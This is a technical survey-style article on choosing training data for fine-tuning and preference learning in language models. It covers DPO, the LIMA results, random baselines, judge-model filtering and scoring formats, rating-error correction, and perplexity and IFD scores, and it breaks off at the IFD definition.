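# Selecting training data for fine-tuning and preference learning in language models

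## What is being selected, and why random choice is the baseline

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further on smaller sets of more deliberately chosen data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. In preference learning, it learns from comparisons in which a person or another model has marked the better of two answers to the same prompt.

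Both kinds of data are plentiful. Public instruction collections contain hundreds of thousands or millions of examples, and models can generate more, but for any given use, much of this data is repetitive, wrong or irrelevant. Data selection means choosing a training set from the candidate pool, which is all the available examples. The selection budget is the maximum number of examples or tokens in the training set.

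### SFT examples and their loss

An SFT example has an instruction, sometimes an accompanying input, and a response. To invent one: the instruction is "Rewrite this sentence in plain English", the input is "The committee effected a cessation of its deliberations", and the response is "The committee stopped talking." Before training, software wraps these parts in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's text from the assistant's, and cuts the result into tokens. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of selection for instruction data, write the loss on an example with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, whose response starts at position $t$, as

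$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x;\theta) = -\sum_{j=t}^{n} \log P(x_j \mid x_{<j};\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is zero when the model gives every correct token a probability of one, and it grows as those probabilities shrink. Because the sum starts at $t$, training does not penalise the model for failing to predict the instruction, though the model still uses the instruction to predict the response.

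Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, which makes the loss easier to interpret. A model that gives each token of a response a probability of one in eight has an average loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens at every step.

### Preference pairs and their loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Suppose the prompt is "My flight lands at 23:40 and the last train leaves at 00:10. Will I make it?" The preferred answer might be "Probably not. Half an hour rarely covers leaving the plane and reaching the platform, so look up a night bus", and the rejected answer might be "Yes, you have thirty minutes." The label records which answer was preferred but not how strongly.

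The older way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score that predicts people's preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, which assumes that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The difference between the two scores is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that people prefer $y_w$, and a margin of 2 means about 88%. Training the reward model minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

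Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised problem has a known best solution, and they rearrange that solution to express the reward through the language model itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In this expression $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the model as SFT left it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the two together. The term $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but the pair and the two models. Write $h(y)$ for the part of the reward without $Z(x)$, that is, $\beta$ times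 the difference between $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ and $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The loss on a pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big).$$

In preference learning, a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contributes almost nothing to the update, while one that it orders wrongly contributes a lot. This is sensible when the labels are right, but a mislabeled pair looks just like one the model has yet to learn and gets the same heavy weight.

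### Terms that later methods rely on

The gradient of a loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. A training step moves the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite the gradient. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through training.

Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of the gradient's square. It divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square, so each parameter gets its own step size. Adam's step for an example can therefore point in a different direction from the raw gradient. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) leave the original parameters fixed and train small added matrices instead. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026),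 the adapters amount to less than 1% of a model's parameters, so their gradients take much less space to store.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings, or two gradients, by the angle between them, regardless of their magnitudes. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

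### The selection problem

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, give the formal version. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a candidate pool of $N$ examples, $B$ the selection budget, and $\theta_{\mathcal{S}}$ the parameters after training on a subset $\mathcal{S}$. The ideal subset minimises the expected loss $\ell$ on examples $z$ from a target task, whose distribution is $P_{\mathcal{T}}$:

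$$\mathcal{S}^* = \arg\min_{\mathcal{S} \subseteq \mathcal{D},\ |\mathcal{S}| = B} L(\mathcal{S}), \qquad \text{where } L(\mathcal{S}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_{\mathcal{T}}}\left[\ell(\theta_{\mathcal{S}}; z)\right].$$

Nobody has the whole target distribution to hand, so a query set of $M$ examples $q_1, \dots, q_M$ stands in for it:

$$\hat{\mathcal{S}} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{S} \subseteq \mathcal{D},\ |\mathcal{S}| = B} \ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\theta_{\mathcal{S}}; q_j).$$

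The query set that stands in for the target task can be very small. For GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, Nayak and colleagues use 8 worked problems to represent a test of 1,319. When the goal is a general assistant, there may be no query set, and selection has to rely on some notion of a good answer instead.

Computing an exact solution is infeasible. The main candidate pool in that study holds about 198,000 examples, and the number of ways to pick 500 of them has more than 1,500 digits. Each subset would need its own training run to measure its loss. Training on each example separately and adding up the results would not work either, because an example's effect on the model depends on what else is in the set.

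Nearly all practical methods therefore score every example on its own, then assemble a set from the scores. The simplest assembly rule takes the $B$ highest-scoring examples. Qin and colleagues also describe a rule that draws examples at random with probability proportional to their scores. The score may be an example's perplexity, the cosine similarity between its embedding and those of the query set, or the match between its gradient and the query set's gradient.

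Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, state the assumptions behind the shortcut of ranking examples once and taking the top. Adding an example never makes the model worse, each addition helps no more than it would have helped a smaller set, and the query examples come from the same distribution as the final test. These assumptions do not fully justify the shortcut. An example is worth less when a near-copy is already in the set, so a strict greedy procedure would rescore the pool after every pick. A single ranking is exactly right only if the value of a set is the sum of its examples' values. The assumption that more data never hurts is also hard to reconcile with the popular claim in this field that a small subset can beat the full set.

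### Three different aims

*A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal of the field as cutting training costs and improving how well models follow instructions. A method can achieve one of these without the other.

If the aim is better data at equal training size, the budget $B$ is fixed, and a selection is judged only by whether its $B$ examples produce a better model than another $B$ would, regardless of the effort needed to find them. This standard may be reasonable for a developer who will ship one model to millions of users.

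If the aim is the same quality for less compute, the price of finding them matters a great deal. Yin and Rush replace the limit on examples with a total budget $K$ that covers both stages:

$$C_{T(\mathcal{S})} + \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} C_{v(x)} \le K,$$

where $C_{T(\mathcal{S})}$ is the cost of training on the chosen subset and $C_{v(x)}$ the cost of scoring example $x$. The sum runs over the whole pool, including everything the method will throw away. Scoring by gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for each example, which is roughly what it costs to train on that example once. A developer who does this with a model as large as the one to be trained has spent as much as a full pass of training over the pool before the real training starts. Expensive scoring makes sense only when a large enough amount of later training can absorb its cost, as *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute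 Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) puts it.

The remaining aim is to buy fewer labels. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points to the rapidly growing cost of manual annotation. A method that needs to know which answer was preferred before it can score a preference pair doesn't reduce this cost, because the label has already been paid for. Reducing it requires active learning, which chooses items before they are labelled.

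### LIMA and "less is more"

The belief that a small, carefully prepared set of examples is enough comes largely from one experiment. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces from a Reddit writing forum and 50 items from an existing instruction dataset, and wrote the other 200 examples themselves. The prompts varied, but the answers kept to the style of a helpful assistant.

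Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude and 58% against Google's Bard, using the April 2023 versions of those products. LIMA also tended to beat a model that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned from the same base model on the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, a popular machine-written instruction set. Zhou and colleagues explained the result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format to answer in.

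Their ablations, experiments that vary one factor at a time, used a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. ChatGPT graded its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

- **Diversity.** Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples gave clearly better results than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The two sites differ in other ways too, as Zhou and colleagues concede.
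- **Quality.** Filtered Stack Exchange data beat an unfiltered sample of the same size by half a point. The filter selected for highly rated posts, but also for length and for an impersonal tone, so the half point does not belong to quality alone.
- **Quantity.** Enlarging the filtered set up to sixteenfold brought no improvement.

The main evidence for "less is more" was that scores stopped rising as training examples were added, but the grading scale weakens that evidence. An answer had to use headings, bullet points or numbered lists to earn the top grade. A model can learn to do that from a few hundred examples and then have no room to improve on such a scale, even if its accuracy is still changing.

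Later work supports this. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned several model families on increasing amounts of data and tested them on tasks with checkable answers. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, but accuracy kept rising along a power law. They also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's data and, separately, on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the maths test and the GSM8K version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time.

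"Less is more" therefore holds only under certain conditions. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) derives some for a simple linear classifier, comparing a subset of hard examples with a random subset of equal size. A small, hard subset was best only when data were abundant and the source of the training labels was reliable; otherwise, keeping all the data was best. A linear classifier is much simpler than a language model, but the paper cites a similar split in published results on AIME, a school mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 56.7% after training on 1,000 chosen examples and 53.3% after training on the 59,000 they came from. On the hardest AIME questions, by contrast, training on 1,000 examples gave 28.4% and training on a million gave 64.9%, though those two sets came from different sources.

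The hypothesis is still in dispute, partly because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format" precisely. Vergara-Browne and colleagues recast it as a question of how long a program must be to get good performance out of a pretrained model. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes is enough. This makes it plausible that good small training sets exist, but gives no reason to think a particular score will find them.

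### Why two baselines are needed

LIMA's human study had no control group of 1,000 examples drawn at random from a common pool, so we cannot separate the benefit of choosing examples well from the benefit of training on fewer. The closest thing to such a control in the paper is the unfiltered Stack Exchange sample.

The effect of choosing better examples is easy to confuse with the effect of training on fewer. In *The Harder The Better* (2025), models trained on a random 5% of Alpaca did better than models trained on all of it, at every size tested. Filtered subsets did better still, but anyone comparing them only with the full dataset would have credited the filter with a gain that random selection also produces. The random baseline avoids this error by training a model on a uniformly random subset of the same size, drawn from the same pool and trained with the same recipe. *Rethinking Data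 Selection* (2026) found that this baseline often beats selection by difficulty.

Comparison with the untrained model, meaning the model before fine-tuning, shows whether training on this pool helps at all. Suppose the untrained model scores 40 on a test, and fine-tuning raises the score to 50 with the full pool, 52 with a random tenth of it and 53 with a selected tenth. The selected tenth scores thirteen points above the untrained model and three above the full pool, but only its one-point lead over the random tenth can be credited to selection.

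Sometimes the model scores higher before fine-tuning than after training on any of the selected subsets. Nayak and colleagues, who note that papers in this area often omit this comparison, found this with Qwen3 4B Base on MMLU-Pro, a hard multi-subject exam. They suggest that the pool may have lacked useful examples or that the exam may have leaked into the pretraining data. Either way, ranking selection methods on that test shows only which one lowered the score least.

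A single random subset can give unusually good or bad results by chance, so Nayak and colleagues draw three, train a model on each and report the average. Subsets with the same number of examples can still differ in how many tokens the model trains on. For example, when each method selected 10,000 examples, Nayak and colleagues' gradient-based method picked shorter texts than the embedding-based methods did.

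## Filtering with a judge model or a trained quality scorer

A judge model is a language model prompted to rate or compare answers. When there is no query set to guide selection, the most direct method is to have a judge rate every example in the candidate pool and then train on the highest-rated ones. A trained quality scorer is a smaller model that does the same job with less compute because it has been trained to predict a judge's ratings.

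### From rating prompt to training set

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied the procedure to the 52,002 examples in Alpaca, with ChatGPT as the judge. The prompt gave ChatGPT an instruction, any accompanying input and the response, and asked it to score the response from 0 to 5 on one chosen quality, accuracy. ChatGPT had to give the score before explaining it, so the explanation could not inform the score.

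The choice of scale depended on the judge as well as the prompt. ChatGPT gave half points, but when Chen and colleagues tried Claude 2 as an alternative, it gave only whole numbers. They concluded that finer selection would need a longer scale.

They chose a threshold of 4.5 after looking at the distribution of scores, which left 9,229 examples, about 18% of the pool. A threshold of 4.0 would have kept 39,000, and a model trained on those beat the full-data model on only two of four test sets. *LegalOne* (2026), a report on a family of legal models, describes a rule with more conditions. Checks that need little compute first remove truncated answers and duplicates. A judge then rates each remaining example from 1 to 10 on several qualities, and the developers discard any example whose overall score or any sub-score is below 7.

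The last step is to inspect what the filter removed. Alpaca's filter removed 88% of the 718 coding examples, leaving 85, compared with 82% of the pool as a whole, and the resulting model was no better than the original at coding. A sample labelled by people gives a more direct check. In *DKL* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B rated question-and-answer pairs about two books from 1 to 10, and the developers kept only those rated 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had flagged as badly formed. It also removed 26% of all the pairs for one book and 32% for the other, so anyone using such a rule would also want to know how many sound pairs it discards.

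AlpaGasus did well by the standards of 2023. GPT-4 compared models' answers to 730 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and the model trained on the selected examples beat both the full-data model and one trained on 9,000 random examples. On 160 prompts, three human raters preferred it to the full-data model 63 times, preferred the full-data model 33 times and called the rest ties. The benchmark results were weaker. On MMLU, a multi-subject exam, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher with the selected examples (38.8) than with random ones (36.9), but lower than with the full dataset (40.9), which was about five times as large.

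### Tags and trained scorers

Besides accuracy, training data can be selected for complexity and diversity, which Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried to measure in *#InsTag* by having ChatGPT tag each query with the user's intentions. The first pass produced more than 100,000 different tags. Dropping those that appeared fewer than 20 times left 8,541, merging variant spellings left 7,157, and merging near-synonyms left 6,587. They then combined tags that almost always occurred together. They measured a query's complexity by its number of tags, and a dataset's diversity by the share of all tags it covered.

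The selection rule sorts the pool by number of tags and works down the list, taking an example only if it has a tag that no other example taken in that pass has. At the end of the list, it clears its record of tags and starts another pass, repeating until it has picked the target number of examples. From 306,044 examples, it picked 6,000 with an average of 16.6 tags each, compared with 4.5 in the pool. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on them scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. Vicuna, trained from the same base model on 125,000 conversations, scored 6.39.

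Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, started from the problem that direct ratings bunch together. They took a request for a birthday message and wrote three progressively more elaborate versions of it. ChatGPT scored the complexity of the four requests 8, 8, 7 and 8 when it rated them separately, and 1, 2, 4 and 6 when it rated them side by side.

DEITA trains two scorers on side-by-side ratings from ChatGPT. For the first, which measures complexity, ChatGPT rewrote the instructions of 2,000 sampled Alpaca examples five times each, adding constraints or reasoning steps. ChatGPT then scored all six versions of each instruction in a single prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model learned to predict the scores. DEITA trains the second scorer, which measures quality, in the same way on responses that ChatGPT had repeatedly improved. To select data, DEITA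 multiplies each example's two scores, sorts the pool by the product and works down the list, skipping any example whose embedding is too similar to that of one already chosen.

Liu and colleagues tested the quality scorer alone on two pools, one of 300,000 examples from strong datasets and one of 100,000 from weaker ones. They selected 6,000 examples with each method, and the figures are MT-Bench scores. Because ChatGPT ratings were expensive, they applied direct rating to only a random 50,000 examples from each pool.

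| Selection method | Strong pool | Weak pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Direct ChatGPT rating, from 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Trained quality scorer, from 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Trained quality scorer, from the whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Direct rating, the AlpaGasus method, did worse than random choice on both pools. The trained scorer helped on the weak pool in every setup, but on the strong pool it only matched random choice until it could pick from all 300,000 examples. One likely reason is that it then kept only the top 2% of the pool rather than the top 12%. With complexity and the diversity filter added, DEITA scored 6.46 on the strong pool, against 6.09 for a rerun of InsTag's selection. Four researchers also compared its answers on 100 prompts with those of the random-choice model, and they preferred DEITA's 34% of the time and the other model's 23%.

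A scorer can be smaller still. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains a simple classifier on the internal representations of a small language model to reproduce the ratings of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Llama 2 7B learned about as well from data filtered by the classifier as from data filtered by DeepSeek-V3, and both filtered datasets mostly beat randomly chosen data.

### How the scoring format limits the judge

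Most of these methods settle the form of the rating once and never test the alternatives. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, varied the form and held everything else fixed. Their pool was 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several models answer each prompt and GPT-4 rates the answers. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) scored every answer in five formats:

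- **Binary.** The judge accepts or rejects the answer.
- **1–5.** The judge picks a whole number from "very poor" to "excellent".
- **0–100.** The judge gives a score out of 100.
- **Anchored.** The judge compares the answer with one fixed answer to the same prompt, choosing among five verdicts from "much better" to "much worse".
- **Tournament.** The judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt, and an answer's score is its average estimated chance of winning.

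The table gives the range across the three judges. The last column shows how often the top-scored answer was among those GPT-4 had rated best. A random pick would be among them 36% of the time.

| Format | Prompts with a tie for top score | Effective number of levels | Top pick matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 77–78% | 1.7–2.0 | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 60–66% | 3.3–4.2 | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 40–47% | 7.0–9.9 | 54–62% |
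| Anchored | 23–67% | 2.7–3.9 | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 4–10% | 13.8–27.7 | 38–54% |

Ties matter because a selector has to break them at random. Under the binary format, an answer has the top score to itself only if the judge accepts it and rejects all the others. Suppose a prompt has four answers and the judge accepts each independently with probability one half. The chance that it accepts exactly one is $4 \times (1/2)^4 = 25\%$, so the top score is tied in the other 75% of cases. The judges did accept roughly half of the answers, and the measured tie rate was close to 75%.

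The 0–100 scale offers 101 levels, but the judges used only 33 to 37 of them and mostly gave multiples of five. Four scores (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70% of DeepSeek's ratings. To count the levels that do useful work, let $p_i$ be the share of answers that receive score $i$. Two answers drawn at random tie with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, and the effective number of levels is the inverse,

$$D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

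DeepSeek's tie probability was 0.143, so its 0–100 scale was equivalent to about 7 equally used levels. A related measure based on Shannon entropy gives slightly higher figures. Across the judges, the two measures give a range of 7 to 12 levels. This is two to three times the resolution of a 1–5 scale, although the 0–100 scale nominally has about twenty times as many levels.

A common way to check a judge can hide this problem. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings agree, by counting the pairs that both put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders ($D$). It has two versions:

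$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{n_0}, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}}.$$

Here $n_0$ is the number of pairs, $n_1$ the number that the judge ties and $n_2$ the number that the reference ranking ties. Suppose three answers have the true order $a > b > c$, and a binary judge accepts $a$ and $b$ and rejects $c$. Of the three pairs, the judge orders two correctly and ties $a$ with $b$, so $\tau_a = 2/3 \approx 0.67$ and $\tau_b = 2/\sqrt{2 \times 3} \approx 0.82$. The value of $\tau_b$ is higher because it penalizes the tie less. But a selector using these scores to pick the best answer has to choose between $a$ and $b$ at random, so it gets $a$ only half the time. On the real data, with DeepSeek as judge, the binary format ranked first of the five by $\tau_b$ and last by $\tau_a$.

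Comparisons avoid many ties but introduce position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second in the prompt. Gondara and colleagues measured it by running 500 comparisons per judge in both orders. Verdicts ranged from +2, when the first answer was much better, to −2, when the second was. If $q$ is the judge's preference for the candidate regardless of position and $b$ is its preference for the first position, the verdict is $q + b$ when the candidate comes first and $-q + b$ when it comes second. Half the sum of the two verdicts is therefore $b$. It averaged −0.33 for DeepSeek and Qwen, a mild preference for the second position, and +0.89 for Nemotron, a strong one for the first. When Nemotron compared an answer with an identical copy, it called a tie only 42% of the time.

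In the tournament, the answer listed earlier in the dataset always came first in the prompt, so the position bias built up. Among prompts with four answers, Nemotron's top choice was the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected without position bias. Running each comparison in both orders, or balancing the positions, would cancel much of the bias.

To test how the formats affect a trained model, the study built training sets from DeepSeek's scores. It kept the best-scored answer to each prompt, then the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those answers. Two baselines chose answers at random or by length. The study fine-tuned 66 models from Qwen3 4B: one for each combination of seven conditions, three set sizes and three random seeds, plus three trained on the whole pool. Four other judges then compared each model's answers to 300 new prompts with the answers that GPT-4 had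 rated highest.

At the 50% size, data selected with the 1–5, 0–100 and anchored formats beat random data under all four judges, by 4 to 11 percentage points in win rate. No format beat another under more than one judge, although the binary format scored below the 1–5 format in all 12 comparisons. At the 10% size, the training sets selected by any two formats shared on average only about 2% of their combined examples. The pool therefore probably contained many different sets of good examples, and a judge using any format could find one. However, the experiment was too small to reliably detect differences between formats unless they were at least about 3 to 5 points. Since the finer scales cost nothing extra, there is little reason to choose a binary verdict.

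### Correcting rating errors

The methods above assume that the ratings are correct. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, examined how often they are wrong. In one example, the question is which part of Donald Trump's body a gunshot injured in 2024, and the response denies that he was shot. The judge gave the response 5 out of 5, probably because the judge's training data ended before the shooting, while a person gave it 1.

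They describe a judge's errors with a transition matrix $T$, in which $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example whose true score is $i$ receives the rating $j$. A perfect judge's matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because the true scores are unknown, they assume that an example and its two nearest neighbours, by embedding, share the same one. Any disagreement among the three ratings must then be due to rating errors. Counting how often each combination of three ratings occurs gives enough equations to solve for both $T$ and the share $p_i$ of examples whose true score is $i$.

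The estimated number of wrong ratings among the $N_i$ examples rated $i$ is then

$$\tilde{N}_i = N_i\left(1 - \frac{T_{ii}\,p_i}{P(\text{rated } i)}\right).$$

Suppose 6% of a pool of 10,000 examples deserve a 5, and a judge gives a 5 to 1,000 examples, including 80% of the deserving ones. The fraction of fives that are correct is then $0.8 \times 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.48$, so 480 are right and 520 are wrong. The method selects the 520 fives that differ most from their neighbours' ratings and replaces them with the score those ratings indicate. A further adjustment limits the number of changes, because 3 is often the most common rating and too many good examples would otherwise be lowered to it.

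Pang and colleagues had three small judge models rate 300,000 examples. They selected 10,000, first by rating and then by distance from neighbouring examples, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model scored 57.4 when fine-tuned on randomly chosen examples and 57.7 when fine-tuned on the full pool.

| Judge | Raw ratings | Corrected ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2 | 60.2 |
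| Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.2 | 61.4 |

Correcting GPT-4o-mini's ratings also helped other methods that used them, raising AlpaGasus from 58.1 to 59.5 and DEITA from 59.7 to 60.6. These gains are consistent but small, and uneven across tasks. More than half of the best result's four-point lead over random choice came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and its score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, was lower than with random choice. The assumption about neighbours is also weakest where accuracy matters most, because a correct sum and the same sum with one wrong digit have nearly identical embeddings but deserve very different scores. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their ratings also cover qualities such as rarity and informativeness, and that averaging over the whole pool reduces the effect of some violations.

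### Wording, length and house style

Small changes to the rating prompt can change the ratings. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five judges rate the same answers from 1 to 5 under slightly different prompts. Listing the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of Qwen3 8B's on one benchmark. The descending order slightly improved GPT-4o's agreement with human scores. Adding a reference answer marked 5 changed even more of GPT-4o's scores and generally improved accuracy, whereas reference answers marked 1 to 4 tended to pull other judges' ratings towards the marked score.

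Judge models also give some scores more often than others. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers, and GPT-4o tended to give a 4. A rule such as "keep everything rated 4 or higher" will therefore keep a different share of the pool when the judge or the wording changes. Selecting a fixed number of the top-ranked examples avoids this, but leaves more ties to break.

Judges also tend to favour long answers and answers in their own style, which is a less visible problem. DEITA may have built a preference for length into its quality scorer, because its prompt for improving responses asked for more depth and detail. In one example from Liu and colleagues, four responses recommend essentially the same book, and the score rises from 2 to 5 as the description gets longer. A model trained on such data will write longer answers, and a judge with the same preference will then rate them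 highly in the evaluation. Selecting by response length scored 5.65 on the weak pool, compared with 5.67 for the trained scorer.

AlpaGasus has a similar weakness. ChatGPT chose the data and GPT-4, from the same company, graded most of the results, so the benchmark scores and human ratings are better evidence. The scoring-format study dealt with the problem more thoroughly. Adjusting for answer length and formatting, such as headings and lists, changed the gains over random choice by less than 2 percentage points. The gains also appeared with judges from Google and xAI, not only with a judge from the same developer as the one that chose the data.

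### Filtering reasoning data

Modern training sets often consist of long worked solutions written by a strong model, called the teacher. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build such sets. In a typical experiment, they made 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on them and averaged its scores on eight maths, coding and science benchmarks. They tested question filters and answer filters separately and got very different results.

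Filtering the questions could improve results, though only about half of the filters beat random selection. For coding questions, having GPT-4o-mini rate the difficulty and keeping the hardest raised the average benchmark score from 39.7 with random selection to 43.0. For maths questions, the best filter kept those that drew the longest responses from GPT-4.1-mini, which raised the average from 35.2 to 41.9. But the filters did not transfer well between subjects. Difficulty ratings barely raised the average for maths questions (to 35.5) and slightly lowered it for science questions. For coding questions, their gain came from the maths and science benchmarks, while the score on the coding benchmarks fell from 28.6 to 27.7.

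Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. One baseline kept a random 31,600 and another kept everything. No filter clearly beat keeping everything, although that baseline had twice as many training examples. The random half allows an equal comparison. Answers that a GPT model had checked for correctness scored lower than the random half in maths and science, and 0.9 points higher in coding. In maths, the full set scored 41.9, the random half 41.6 and the checked half 40.0. They dropped answer filtering from their final recipe. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which describes a model that reasons about images and text, reports a similar outcome with simpler filters. Removing examples by difficulty or length lowered the model's results, so the final training set kept all 583,000.

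One plausible explanation is that a strong teacher gives too few bad answers for removing them to make up for the data lost in filtering. Filtering has more to remove when outright failures are common. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained Qwen3.5 9B on recordings of a model carrying out tasks on websites. Qwen3.5 9B completed 37.0% of 381 test tasks when trained on all 2,999 recordings, and 41.5% when trained on only the 2,322 that a judge had marked as successful.

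*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a general-purpose model, compares quality filters of different strictness. The strictest filter kept about 1.15 million SFT examples, and the resulting model averaged 68.8 on six benchmarks, against 68.0 with a looser filter that kept 1.83 million. The score on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, fell from 77.6 to 75.4, while the score on BBH rose by 3.5 points. No model was trained on 1.15 million randomly chosen examples for comparison, so the results do not show that the filter caused the 0.8-point gain. *SWE-Master* (2026), a report on a software-engineering agent, compares its filter with random selection, but the filter uses test results instead of a judge. It keeps only the problems that the teacher model solved on some attempts and failed on others. The resulting agent fixed 57.8% of the issues in its benchmark, against 54.2% for one trained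 on a random sample of all the successful attempts.

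## Scoring examples by how the model itself responds to them

An example that teaches one model something new may be routine for another, but a judge model gives it the same rating whichever model later trains on it. The methods in this section therefore compute a score from a language model's own predictions, ideally those of the model to be trained. They need no query set, and most need no judge. The methods that use the least compute rely only on the loss, which takes one or two forward passes per example. Others track how the loss or its gradient changes during training.

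### Perplexity

The simplest score is the perplexity of the response given its instruction. Training on a response that the model already predicts well will change the model little, which is the argument for keeping the examples with the highest perplexity. But a response can also be hard to predict because it is wrong, garbled or unrelated to the question, and perplexity does not separate these faults from real difficulty. Keeping the middle of the range drops both what the model already knows and the highest-perplexity examples, where errors are concentrated. However, it also loses the hardest sound examples and requires two cut-offs instead of one.

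In *LEAD*, Lin, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested the top of the range as one of several baselines. They selected 15,000 examples from a pool of about 600,000, fine-tuned three models and averaged the scores on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval (a coding test) and TyDiQA (question answering in 11 languages).

| Selection method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.7 | 47.6 | 66.5 |
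| Highest perplexity | 58.2 | 48.2 | 67.7 |
| Highest IFD (explained below) | 58.5 | 46.7 | 65.5 |
| Longest responses | 59.7 | 50.0 | 67.2 |
| Full pool | 60.3 | 52.5 | 67.3 |

Selecting high-perplexity examples beat random selection by about a point or less on average, but results varied widely between benchmarks. With Mistral 7B, it raised the TyDiQA score from 38.0 to 52.7 and lowered the GSM8K score from 33.5 to 22.8. Selecting the longest responses did better on two of the three models.

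### Instruction-following difficulty

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, objected that a high loss may have nothing to do with the instruction. A response full of rare names is hard to predict whatever the question was. Their score, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), corrects for this by comparing the loss on a response $y$ with and without its instruction $x$:

$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)},$$

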